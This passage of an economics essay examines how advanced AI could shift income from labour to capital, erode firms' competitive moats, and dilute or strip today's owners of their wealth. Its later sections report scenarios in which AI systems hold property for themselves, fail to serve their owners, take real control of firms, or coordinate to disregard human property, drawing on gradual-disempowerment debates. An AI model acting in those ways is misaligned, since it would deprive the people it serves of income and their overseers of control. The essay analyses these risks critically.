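These objections are mainly about when the last tasks will be automated, but timing matters a great deal to workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also builds on weak links, with σ = 0.5. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, to which it attaches no probability, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15% a year, and labour's share falls from 60% to 45%. The model omits further improvement in machines already in use before 2024,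 which could help to sustain labour's share. Even so, it shows that weak links protect that share only if automation slows down and the machines' output gets cheap.

### When the human being is part of the product

In the conversation with Patel, Imas describes a relational sector, made up of goods and services that buyers value partly because a person took part in making them. Machines can't provide that human involvement, however good they get. The number of people is limited, so their work would stay scarce when everything else is plentiful.

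Imas thinks ordinary jobs are a better guide to the relational sector than the ballerinas people usually picture. Doctors, for example, fill in insurance forms, call pharmaceutical companies and talk to patients. Suppose AI takes over everything except giving the diagnosis and supporting the patient. If patients will pay extra for a person to do that, the doctor's job belongs to the relational sector, even if machines do most of the work. Horses had no such protection from engines, because travellers only wanted to make the journey.

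The relational sector's share of income depends on how quickly people get enough of everything else. Suppose buyers spend $50 on machine-made goods and $50 on human services. Machines then produce ten times as many goods, while spending on human services stays at $50. If people will buy all the goods only at a twentieth of the old price, spending on goods falls to $25, and the human share of spending rises from half to two thirds. If they will buy them all at a fifth of the old price, spending on goods doubles to $100, and the human share falls to a third.

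Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Imas says that economists lack the data, and proposes asking buyers what they would pay for a service with and without a person involved in each part. In an experiment by Imas and colleagues, people paid more for a unique art print by a human artist than for one by AI. This suggests that a preference for human work exists, but not that it is strong or common enough to support most of the workforce. The preference might also fade as people get used to AI therapists and tutors. Imas suggests that evolution might preserve it, because people who want human company are more likely to find partners and have children.

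### New goods, and people who never have enough

Trammell's main reply is that machines will also make things that do not exist yet. A Mongolian economist in 1400, asked what would be scarce once machines could do most work, might have predicted that people would soon have all the yogurt, yurts and horses they could use and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found a vast range of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects the same pattern in the future, though he says it could go either way.

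The example shows that wants can keep up with production for centuries. It is weaker evidence about labour's share, because people helped make all those new things and labour kept receiving most of the income. Singers are also a much narrower group than Imas's doctors and tutors. Imas nevertheless accepts that labour's share could go to zero if new machine-made goods appear fast enough and new relational goods don't. Surveys can't settle this because, as Patel points out, nobody can measure demand for a drug that AI has yet to invent.

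Even if most people eventually have enough machine-made goods, a few may not. In Trammell's example, one person soon has enough, while another wants to explore the universe. The explorer has more use for capital in the future and so saves more. In the long run, people like the explorer own most of the wealth. Nearly all of their spending goes to capital, so capital's share of total income ends up close to 100% too.

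Suppose two people each own $100 of capital that earns 10% a year. Each year, one spends 80% of that income on human services and reinvests the rest. The other spends 20% on machine-made goods and reinvests the rest. At first, 40% of their combined income pays for human work. If the return stays at 10%, after 50 years the first person has about $270 of capital and the second about $4,700, and only 4% of their combined income pays for human work. The people who do that work still earn nearly three times as much as they did at the start.

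Patel sees the beginnings of this in Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which builds data centres. Imas replies that if people have enough machine-made goods, the return on capital falls, giving the rich less reason to save and more reason to spend. Imas also argues that most rich people have wanted admiration more than endless accumulation, and have used their money to buy things and build libraries. But Imas has no answer to the possibility that a few exceptions could take over the economy. Trammell adds that such people have always existed, but have not done so because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

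### The return on the next machine, and land

Albrecht doubts that accumulating so much capital will remain worthwhile. Unless human work becomes worthless, capital's share can approach 100% only if the capital stock grows without limit. People will keep adding to it only while the next machine earns more than its depreciation plus the 3–5% a year that savers want for delaying their spending. The return would have to stay above that level however much capital there was. If it falls below, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

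For AI hardware that loses 30% of its value each year, the hurdle is at least 33%. But obsolescence is a weaker barrier than that figure suggests, because the hurdle is a percentage of the machine's price. Next year's buyer pays less for the same computing power, so the machine can bring in less and still clear 33%.

Albrecht also expects returns to fall because production may need land or some other input that nobody can make more of. Whether this would stop accumulation early depends on how important the fixed input is. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5% of world income, which makes the obstacle small if the elasticity between resources and machines is one. Resources then keep their 5% share however many machines there are. Suppose machines no longer need workers, and $100 of machinery brings in $30 a year. Ten times as many machines lower each one's income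 by 11%, and a million times as many cut it in half. If owners need 10% a year to cover wear and impatience, they stop adding machines only when they have about 3.5 billion times as many as at the start. If they need 25%, they stop at 38 times as many. Even a 38-fold increase would cut labour's share from about half to under 3% in an economy like Restrepo's where people and machines start out contributing equally.

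With a lower elasticity, resources can limit output even though their share today is small. If everything except resources becomes unlimited, the formula used for unlimited software implies that output can rise at most by a factor of 0.05^(σ/(σ−1)), which is 20 at σ = 0.5 and only 3.6 at σ = 0.3. An economy takes about a century to become 20 times larger if it grows by 3% a year, but less than 12 years at 30%, so fast growth could reach this limit quite soon.

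A shortage of land, though, would move income from the owners of machines to the owners of land, not back to workers. Rognlie (2016) finds a milder version of this in large developed economies, where scarcer land and costlier building have reduced the supply of housing but raised rents enough to more than offset this, increasing capital's share of income.

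## Whether money buys a firm a lasting lead when AI does its work

Capital's share of income can rise without any one firm pulling ahead, as it did in the town with the delivery vans. The same may happen with AI if every firm can rent the same systems, because the richest firm may then gain little from its wealth. But if AI can do everything a firm needs, the richest firm can buy more of everything than its rivals can.

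### Why money has needed talent

At present, according to L Rudolf L, money is surprisingly bad at producing results, because results depend on talented people. An investor who knows little about rocket engines cannot easily tell a great engineer from a good one. Great engineers are rare, and many of them care more about a project than about their pay. The Wright brothers had only a bicycle shop behind them when they beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to fly. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX existed and had $4.7 billion in 2000, yet SpaceX left it far behind. (One reader disputes this example, because SpaceX also had money from investors and contracts and, by the reader's account, never had less than its rival.)

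Newcomers without wealth rely on investors needing more than money to build a product. Suppose two founders with no savings sell an investor 20% of their company for $5 million. They keep the other 80% because the investor could not have built the product without them.

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that includes a revised version of the argument, explains how AI would change this. Today a firm that wants a star researcher has to find one and outbid everyone else. If the star is an AI system, any firm with enough chips can run a copy. The copies compete with one another, so the price of talent falls. A human mathematician may also refuse dull work, but an AI one will work on whatever its user pays for. Once AI systems become better than the best employees, the investor no longer needs the two founders and can keep the whole company. Venture funds might even turn money directly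 into hundreds of start-ups run by AI.

A bigger budget could then make at least one great success much more likely. Suppose each start-up has a 1% chance of becoming a great success, whatever happens to the others. A newcomer who can afford ten start-ups has about a 10% chance of at least one success, while a fund that can afford 500 has a 99% chance. The fund's odds would be worse if all 500 ran on copies of one model, because they would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

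Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to L Rudolf L, restates the argument in terms of personal fortunes. In this version, AI gives everyone equally good investment advice, so all fortunes grow at the same rate, and someone with $1 billion stays a hundred times richer than someone with $10 million. That would keep the rich ahead without giving any firm a lasting advantage, because a dollar earns the same return whoever invests it. L Rudolf L's claim that newcomers will not defeat the rich requires large sums to achieve things that small ones cannot.

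### What readers replied

The reader who pointed out that rich companies often lose to newcomers gave Google as an example. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the company had talented staff, its own chips and data centres, enormous amounts of data and plenty of cash. Yet at the time it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic, so something else must have held it back, perhaps slow decisions or reluctance to disturb a profitable business. AI employees would fix only some of these problems, because somebody would still have to choose what they work on.

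Another reader predicts that once AI labour is easy to buy, value will move to whatever production runs short of next, which could be chip factories, electricity or rare earth minerals. When the reader wrote, the chip designer Nvidia was already worth more than any company competing directly to build the best AI. L Rudolf L answered that chip factories and power stations are also capital. The reader replied that ice cream trucks are too, but owning one is nothing like owning a rare earth refinery. On this view, "capital" was a useful category while all employers had about equal trouble finding labour, but it becomes too broad once AI removes that trouble.

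The reader also expects the new shortages to set today's powerful companies against one another. Walmart, most of Amazon's business, food producers and companies funded by advertising all depend on ordinary people having money to spend. A supplier of chips to other AI companies does not depend on them in the same way. Some advantages of wealth also disappear at once. A rich company can wear down an opponent in court with paperwork only while lawyers are expensive.

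L Rudolf L and this reader can both be right, because owners of capital as a group may gain while most existing firms lose their position. Alexander notes that the computing revolution did not enrich IBM, and the internet did not enrich Yahoo. Nvidia looks like a good bet for the early stages, but its work is intellectual, so a superintelligent AI could eventually replace it.

### An advantage that anyone can rent

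Competitors usually stay out of a market because entering it costs money they may never get back. Tye distinguishes fixed costs, which stay the same however much a firm produces, from sunk costs, which it cannot recover when it leaves. A bus company's buses are a fixed cost, but it can sell them, whereas a software firm cannot recover what it paid its programmers if nobody buys the program.

Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, worked out what would happen without sunk costs. In a perfectly contestable market, a newcomer can make the product as well and as cheaply as the established firm, buyers regard the two products as equal, and any firm can leave without loss. If a bus company overcharges on a route in such a market, a rival can bring in its own buses, charge slightly less, and move those buses elsewhere if the profit disappears. This threat is enough to hold even a monopolist to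 a normal profit.

AI is making the program itself cheap to produce. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's AI system Claude, translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, writing more than 800,000 lines of new code. The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. In both projects, the developers were rewriting their own program and could read the original code. A rival usually doesn't have access to that code, and would still have to find customers after building its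 own version.

Cheaper production does not by itself raise a firm's profits for long. Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to cut the cost of a tax return from $100 to $20. If no other firm has the system, the firm can charge $90 and keep $70. Once its competitors rent the same system, they undercut one another until the price is close to $20. Customers then get most of the saving left after the AI developer's charge, which depends on competition among developers. The investor Jordi Visser, quoted in *Some simple economics of AI?*, expects the same across the economy, with more companies able to start and fewer able to dominate.

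Baumol warned that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable. A newcomer that plans to enter a market briefly and then leave must also make some profit before the established firm cuts its price. If that firm can change its prices within the hour, a rival may expect to earn nothing and stay away, even if the product is cheap to copy.

Customers can avoid this by making their own copy of the product. Catalini's *Surviving the AI Moatpocalypse* describes companies that cancel software subscriptions after recreating the tenth of the features they use. These companies don't need to win anyone else's business, so a price war doesn't threaten them. The seller can then charge little more than it would cost a customer to build and maintain its own version. A good supplier can still offer something better than that version because it sees what many customers need.

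### What cheap copying does to a firm's value

An invented software company earns $20 million a year more than it needs to stay in business. Investors value $1.10 next year the same as $1 today. If the extra profit lasted forever, it would be worth 20/0.1, or $200 million, today. If it lasts only t years, it is worth this much, in millions of dollars:

V = 200 × (1 − 1/1.1^t)

Three years of the profit are worth about $50 million, and two months about $3 million.

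Suppose a rival would need $50 million and three years to make an equally good product, and competition would then leave each firm with $5 million a year of extra profit. That income would be worth $50 million when the product was ready, but only $38 million three years earlier, when the rival has to decide whether to invest. So the rival stays out, and the company keeps its $20 million a year.

Then AI cuts the cost of copying to $1 million and the time to two months. The rival can pay $1 million for something worth $49 million, so it enters. Others follow until a newcomer can expect to earn only about $100,000 a year, just enough to repay the cost of copying. The original company gets two more months of its old profit and then earns as little as everyone else.

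| Cost of copying | Time needed | What rivals do | Value of the company's extra profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Three years | Stay out | $200 million |
| $50 million | Two months | Stay out | $200 million |
| $1 million | Three years | Enter | $51 million |
| $1 million | Two months | Enter | $4 million |

Rivals enter only if copying is cheap enough. Once they decide to enter, the time copying takes determines how long the company can keep its profit. In this example, fast copying does the company no harm while it remains expensive. The company would also lose less if buyers distrusted the copies or if rivals feared a price war.

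The company may be able to stay ahead by spending more on compute. Suppose $10 million a year pays for constant improvements, so that rivals are always copying an old version, and customers pay an extra $16 million a year for the latest one. The company makes a profit of $6 million a year, which is worth $60 million today. If a rival spends the same amount, each is ahead about half the time, so each takes in $8 million a year and loses $2 million, until the one with less money gives up. In this case, having more money does protect the company, as L Rudolf L expects.

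The spending protects the company only if customers care about the improvements. If they would pay just $8 million extra for the latest version, the spending would lose money even without a rival. Most buyers of invoicing software probably have little use for a slightly cleverer program. A slightly better system is worth far more in winner-take-all contests, and Catalini gives cybersecurity and patentable inventions as examples.

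A newcomer can also use other people's money. If AI turns money into results as reliably as L Rudolf L expects, lenders have less reason to prefer an established firm to a new one that runs the same systems. The established firm would then lose much of its advantage, although people with money to invest would still have an advantage over people without it.

### When checking becomes the scarce work

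Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will increasingly compete on their ability to check AI's work and answer for its mistakes. More computing power makes it cheaper to have AI do a task, but checking the result still takes the time of experienced people, who are scarce. Chatbots and image generators spread early partly because users can see within seconds whether the output is good, but a flaw in a bridge design or a company's strategy may not show for years.

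In their simplified formula, the cost of a check is

wage × time until the result is known / experience

Experienced people check work faster but are paid more. Catalini and colleagues assume that pay rises faster than speed. Someone with four times the experience might check four times as fast but charge eight times as much, so each check would cost twice as much. The conclusion that advanced work gets harder to check depends on this assumption. If pay rose more slowly than speed, hiring the most experienced people would make checking cheaper.

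AI could also do the checking, but a checker built like the system it checks tends to miss the same mistakes. The firm would then see few errors in its reports and think it was safe.

Since customers cannot easily judge AI's work, a firm can sell them a guarantee that covers the cost of errors. Suppose two firms each use AI to make a million decisions a year. One in a hundred unchecked decisions goes wrong and costs $500 to put right, and checks catch every error. A firm that checks 60% of its decisions pays out $2 million a year, and one that checks 90% pays out $500,000. If the extra checks cost less than $1.5 million a year, the firm that checks more can offer the same guarantee at a lower price.

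A firm has to pay for those checks in advance and hold reserves for the failures they miss. Rich firms can do both more easily. This reduces their losses, which makes insurance and borrowing cheaper and lets them grow faster. Catalini and colleagues therefore conclude that "the financial moat persists" even if everyone can get equally good AI. This supports part of L Rudolf L's conclusion for a different reason, because firms now use their money to pay for trust instead of talent.

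One of their own examples shows a way round this moat. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, launched an insured voice agent. It obtained a certificate based on simulated attacks, and outside insurers could then take on the risk. A small firm may likewise be able to pay an insurer to cover its work instead of building up reserves. As with the tax returns, reserves would give no firm a lead if any firm could rent them. A firm would instead need evidence of reliability that gets it a lower premium than its rivals pay.

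The advantage depends on two further conditions. First, customers or courts have to penalise firms for their mistakes, because otherwise a careless firm can undercut a careful one. Second, checking AI's work has to stay difficult, yet people can already check mathematical proofs and predicted protein structures without retracing how AI found them. Each correction an expert makes can also become training data that helps AI replace the expert. Catalini and colleagues accept that the advantage may not last.

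### What rivals still cannot copy

Records of past work can protect a firm, some much more than others. Finished contracts and working code help an AI system learn a job, but Catalini and colleagues expect general models to learn most of that anyway. Records of what went wrong are harder to replace. They include a lawyer's corrections to a draft, an engineer's reasons for stopping a release, and reports of near misses. Few of these are public, and old firms in complicated industries have decades of them.

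Such firms often also have licences, which a rival cannot get by writing better software. Cheap programming may even help them. Banks and insurers have long had worse software than their young competitors. AI makes those competitors' products as easy to copy as anyone else's. It also lets the banks and insurers modernise their software without outbidding the competitors for engineers, and they keep their licences, reserves and customers.

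Physical plant still protects its owner from competition, as software once did, because a rival has to spend a lot of money on a chip factory or a power station and wait years before it can sell anything. Being rich therefore still helps a great deal in these industries. This protection will weaken if robots make construction much cheaper and faster, but a rival would still need a site and permission to build.

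Networks are the most disputed case. A holiday-rental site attracts guests because it has many homes, and owners list their homes because it has many guests. AI agents could weaken this advantage, since an owner's agent could list the same house on five sites and keep the calendars in sync, while a guest's agent compares all five. Catalini and colleagues think a network is safer if its users also make it more trustworthy. For example, a payment company that handles more transactions sees more unusual frauds and disputes, and can use them to improve its checks.

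They expect cheap AI work to allow much smaller firms, in some cases one person directing many AI agents. But experts at checking that work may end up in a few large firms that can afford to guarantee the results. Many tiny producers could then depend on those few firms, so the number of start-ups would be a poor measure of competition.

### Moat ratings and software shares

By early 2026 investors were worrying that AI would make it easier to compete with established service companies, Morningstar's *Markets brief* reported. Morningstar, an investment research firm, reviewed its moat ratings for 132 companies that seemed especially vulnerable. A company has a wide moat if analysts think its unusually high profits will more likely than not last at least 20 years, and a narrow moat if they expect at least ten, according to Morningstar's *Chart of the Week*.

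| Change in rating | Companies |
|---|---|
| Wide to narrow | 20 |
| Wide to none | 2 |
| Narrow to none | 18 |
| Narrow to wide | 2 |
| No change | 90 |

Analysts therefore lowered the ratings of 30% of the companies. Enterprise software, computer services and payroll processing did worst. Nearly half of the downgraded companies had relied on switching costs, the trouble and expense of changing supplier, according to Morningstar's *AI isn’t an economic moat killer, but it will disrupt industries*. AI can now do some of the work of switching, such as moving a customer's data. Companies with network effects had the lowest rate of downgrades. The only two upgrades went to Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, internet security companies with network effects.

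These results fit the argument that AI weakens protection based on tedious work. The scoring system counted opportunities from AI as well as threats, but the ratings are forecasts that nobody can yet check against ten years of profits. Because Morningstar chose companies that looked vulnerable, the 30% is weak evidence about firms in general.

The ratings are also hard to reconcile with the doubts about networks. Morningstar regards the travel company Booking Holdings as well protected because it brings together a huge number of small hotels, which a rival could not win with better technology alone. Catalini and colleagues would expect the hotels' agents to list their rooms elsewhere easily. Evidence that hotels and travellers have started using several sites at once, and that the commissions hotels pay have then fallen, would support their view over Morningstar's.

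Share prices have not settled the question either. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, a commentary published in August, called the sell-off in software shares a "misguided panic". Ehsan (2026), in *Investors Pulled $700 Million From IGV Hours Before Snowflake Reignited Software*, reported that the leading software fund was still down for the year in early September, when investors withdrew $700 million in one day. A month later American software shares reached their highest level of 2026, which Sunil (2026), in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, attributed to both higher expected earnings and fading fears about AI. By mid-October one software fund had gained 41% since April, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*.

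Share prices can recover even if moats have become less durable. In the formula used for the invented company, profits that last ten years are worth 28% less than the same yearly profits over 20 years, but a 39% rise in yearly profits would make up the loss. AI could cause both changes at once by cutting a software company's costs now and helping its rivals catch up sooner.

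## The case that today's owners may not keep their capital

If AI makes capital as a whole more valuable, an investor who holds shares in every listed company should gain without having to predict which firms will keep their advantage over competitors.

Today's owners could lose out in three ways. Their wealth could grow more slowly than total wealth, which is dilution. Somebody cleverer could legally divert the income from their assets and leave them with only the title. Or somebody could seize the assets, which is expropriation. These are different problems, though writers on AI often conflate them. A family that suffers only dilution may still get richer every year, and a law against seizure doesn't protect a shareholder who has signed a bad contract.

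### Dilution without theft

Beren's May 2024 argument is mainly about dilution. It assumes that people own all the capital at first and that nobody steals any of it, while AI systems that can accumulate their own money take over a growing share of the economy's work.

Today's owners may fall behind if AI creates kinds of capital that hardly exist yet. Factories and railways made some people richer than the great landowners, though they had started with much less. To keep their place, owners of old assets have to keep moving money into new ones, often before anyone knows which will be valuable.

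Buying an index fund would not guarantee today's owners their share of the economy, because share indexes hold established companies, and in times of rapid change most growth goes to new ones. Suppose the companies in an index are worth $100 billion and make up the whole economy. Ten years later they are worth $150 billion, and firms founded since then are worth another $150 billion. The fund's investors are 50% richer but own half of the total instead of all of it. The fund can buy the new firms when they list their shares, but only at prices that already include their early growth. Investing earlier is often difficult because many young firms need little outside money. Beren mentions industrialists who borrowed enough for one factory or mine and paid for the next out of profits.

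Owners could still collect all the gains if they charged each borrower the most that borrower could pay, but they would have to know what each project was worth. Feudal landlords came close to doing this because a field's yield was easy to predict and tenants had nowhere else to go, so they could take nearly everything above what a tenant needed to live. But a man who wanted to build a mill knew much better than the landlord what the site could earn. The gap in knowledge between an AI system and its lender could be wider still. Suppose an AI system borrows $1 million at 20% for a project that it correctly expects to return 60%. The lender is content, because such loans usually earn 20%, and the AI system keeps $400,000, which it can use to borrow less the next year.

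If newcomers gain some fraction of the total in each round of investment, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically:

share after n rounds = (1 − leak)^n

| Leak per round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 70 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 49% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 3% | practically nothing | practically nothing |

Beren uses a 1% leak as an illustration, but at that rate the original owners still have about half after 70 rounds. The claim that a few economic generations are enough depends on a much bigger leak. Beren thinks newcomers probably take more than half of the value, both in the Industrial Revolution and today, but gives no data for this. Beren also doesn't say how long a round lasts. If a round is the time the capital stock takes to double, and the stock grows by 30% a year, a 50% leak brings the original owners below 1% of the total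 within 19 years, while a 1% leak takes about 1,200 years.

Owners can still grow richer as their share of wealth shrinks. A family whose wealth grows by 10% a year in an economy that grows by 15% is 17 times richer after 30 years, but its share of the total has fallen by almost three quarters. Beren similarly expects most people to live far better than today while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero over decades or even centuries.

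Statisticians could look for dilution by tracking everyone who owned assets in, say, 2026, along with their heirs. Under dilution, the group's real wealth would rise while its share of all wealth fell. The same thing happens in an ordinary boom when other people gain wealth faster. To tell whether people as a whole were losing share to AI systems, statisticians would need to know what those systems earn and own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital.

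### What happened to the landowners

Beren compares today's owners to the landed aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed enormous investment, so they were extremely well placed to benefit. Within one or two centuries they were a minor force, even in many countries that had no political revolution.

The history of landed families shows that owning the main asset of one age doesn't secure the main asset of the next, but it is less clear evidence of the reasons. Some landowners moved into industry early, such as the Duke of Bridgewater, who opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester. Plenty of noble families are still well off, and Beren grants that a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did. Elsewhere, revolutions and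 land reforms took estates by force, so those owners lost their wealth to expropriation rather than dilution. Separating the causes would require following a sample of landed families and counting how many stuck to farmland, how many spent the money and how many lost it to the state, which Beren doesn't do.

A more serious difficulty is that the mill owners who overtook the landlords were working for themselves. An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants is more like the mill's steam engine, whose earnings went to the mill owner. If every landowner in 1780 had employed loyal industrialists in proportion to the size of the estate, the aristocracy would presumably have kept its share. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems will hold property for themselves, or at least fail to serve the people who pay for them.

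### Could AI systems become owners?

Tom Davidson's reply to Kulveit and colleagues, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to people, though perhaps to rather few of them. If AI systems earn wages, competition among ever more of them could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. Davidson also sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own anything. A business owner can keep up with rivals by letting an AI system run the firm unsupervised, and still keep the profits.

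Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. They argue that under present law people and AI systems each have reason to disable the other first, and that regular trade would give both sides something to lose. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether such systems would soon own everything. Goldstein and Salib replied that much depends on whether people keep an absolute, or at least a comparative, advantage in producing something.

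thezvi expects that AI systems with the right to own capital would end up with all of it. They would not even have to be better investors, provided they spent less. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all capital and everyone earns 10% a year. People spend three tenths of their return, while the AI systems reinvest all of theirs. The AI systems then own half of all capital after about 166 years. If everyone earns 50% a year, it takes 44. People might still benefit if the AI systems cared about them, since a well-disposed system could give its income away, as *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests.

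Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI systems owning capital, but they expect these to be stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get round a rule the more it costs them, and countries without the rule may grow faster. Beren is more hopeful, since there is little money in building an AI system that serves itself instead of its buyer. But a company whose human directors sign whatever its AI system drafts would probably satisfy the letter of most bans on AI ownership.

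### Keeping the title and losing the income

Shareholders have long had little control over the companies they own. Managers know more about the company and work there every day, while an investor with a stake in thousands of firms has little reason to study any of them. Beren expects shareholders' control to weaken further when AI systems run firms that human investors can barely understand, and thinks real control may pass to the AI systems long before ownership does.

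Kulveit, answering Davidson in the comments, gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, Britain's tax office. Kings once had a large say in what its forerunners collected, and could spend the money. The office still collects taxes in the king's name, but he now has little say in it. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their powers largely through rebellion or the threat of it. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like seizure than gradual loss.

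Owners can defend an asset only if they know what is happening to it. A share is an entry in a register, so its holder relies on accounts, auditors, news and courts to find out whether the company still makes money and whether shareholders get their part. Suppose an outside investor owns 10% of a company that earns $100 million a year and pays it all out. The managers set up a second company, which they own, and it charges the first $60 million a year for software. The investor's income drops from $10 million to $4 million. In many countries the investor could sue, but would first have to notice the scheme and then prove what the software was really worth, and AI systems might have designed the contract to survive such a lawsuit. AI also makes false evidence easier to produce. A forger could use fake accounts, news reports and video of a collapse that never happened to persuade people to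 sell a sound investment.

This weakness is old. For most of history, false documents were as easy to write as true ones, but merchants, banks and newspapers still found ways to earn trust. AI systems can fake accounts, but they can also audit them. Wealth would probably last best where trusted institutions survive, and small investors would depend on them most because they cannot pay to have claims verified privately.

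Good AI advisers would help too. Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget to get equally good AI investment advice, and Davidson thinks this could fail only if AI were badly misaligned (did not do what its users wanted). This is a good reply to the worry that people are too slow or ignorant to keep up, since an investor's AI system can be as quick as a manager's. But fast-growing private firms may still turn small investors away. The adviser must also be loyal, and most investors could check that only by asking another AI system.

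Losses of this kind would create a gap between what companies earn and what outside shareholders receive. Companies would pay more to firms that insiders own, and buyouts would happen at prices that looked low a few years later. Ownership statistics would not reveal these losses, because the same people would still own the shares. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

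### Who enforces the title?

A contract or share register is worth little unless courts and police enforce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development whom thezvi quotes, compares trusting in human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Even if AI systems obey the law, owners need a state willing to protect them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states look after their citizens partly because they need them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and police can refuse orders, and officials and judges use discretion in applying the law. AI could take over all these roles. Elections might continue, but a government that got its money from AI firms and its security from machines would risk little by ignoring voters. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration", which arose because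 states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which live off oil or other resources instead of taxing their people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a tax on AI use, says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money funds much public spending. The Gulf states are better evidence that citizens of such states lose political voice. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can use resource money to keep elites and the army loyal. Citizens can live comfortably under such a government, but their comfort depends on its goodwill. That dependence would matter even more to people who lived entirely on dividends or state payments, because, like a pensioner who loses the pension, they could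 not fall back on work if the money stopped.

Davidson accepts much of this for ordinary citizens but doubts that everyone would lose power. If alignment worked, the people at the top of governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to keep their power. Kulveit replies that the nominal head of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. Small shareholders have reason to worry under either view.

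Trammell and Patel think people could keep a political voice even if production didn't need them, because power can also come from being "sufficient for destruction". AI may spread that ability widely, for example by helping people engineer viruses. They hope for a system in which people have enough of it to demand a say, but not enough to cripple the world. Kulveit objects, in a comment on their essay, that viruses endanger people but not a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, a self-interested state would want to reduce the danger posed by a large free population, and predictive policing could stop a revolt before it formed. It is also hard to see how millions of people could hold such weapons without anyone ever using one. Sabotaging data centres would threaten the machines themselves, but AI systems might also be much better at guarding them.

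Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, hopes that the AI systems themselves would protect human property. He compares this to Alaska, where the other 49 states could change the constitution, take about $1 trillion of non-federal wealth and easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because everyone else would then fear being next and would stop working and investing. After the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories, Russian industrial output fell by 80%, though there was also a civil war at the time. AI systems that owned property would have a similar reason to leave people's property alone, even if those people produced nothing.

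In AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked Assadi why AI systems would not simply stop respecting the property of owners who do nothing useful. Assadi answered that each kind of AI system can expect to become obsolete too, and so will not want a rule that lets others seize the property of the useless. This argument requires that AI progress continues and that older systems cannot keep up by upgrading themselves. Assadi accepts that it fails if one system outgrows all the others, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they no longer need property. AI systems might also agree to respect only one another's property, which thezvi finds quite likely because groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often been treated this way. Even if Assadi's proposal succeeds, it has the drawback that it makes expropriation less likely by creating independent AI owners, who could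 dilute everyone else's share.

Expropriation would appear in the data as transfers of title without consent or fair payment. There might be some warning in asset prices, because buyers who expected a government to seize assets would pay less for them than for equally productive assets where seizure was less likely. A general fall in asset prices would be much weaker evidence, since higher interest rates or faster obsolescence could also cause it.

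## How well capital has replaced labour so far

How much the owners of machines earn as a group depends on how easily firms can replace people with machines. Restrepo's model and Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model differ on this point. Most evidence from the past suggests that capital and labour are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, but whether that evidence applies to AI is much less clear.

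### What the estimates have in common

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They put the long-run elasticity for the whole American economy between 0.45 and 0.87 and rejected a value of one, at which income shares would stay the same however much capital accumulated. The estimates differed mainly because the studies made different assumptions about technology.

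Those assumptions matter because substitution and new technology can produce the same figures. *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) uses data on American private industry, where capital per worker grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2021 and wages grew by 0.9% a year relative to the cost of using capital. If technology favoured neither input, the elasticity of substitution was 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9, and capital and labour were substitutes. But new machines may have been taking over people's tasks, in which case firms would have bought more of them even at constant wages. If the elasticity was 0.5, rising wages explain 0.45 percentage points of the 1.7, and labour-saving technology explains the other 1.25. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that such data cannot distinguish between the two explanations without a further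 assumption.

Young assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of different inputs are unrelated to one another, and calls this assumption "heroic". It gives an elasticity of about one half. (Jones and Tonetti, citing an earlier draft, give 0.4 to 0.5.)

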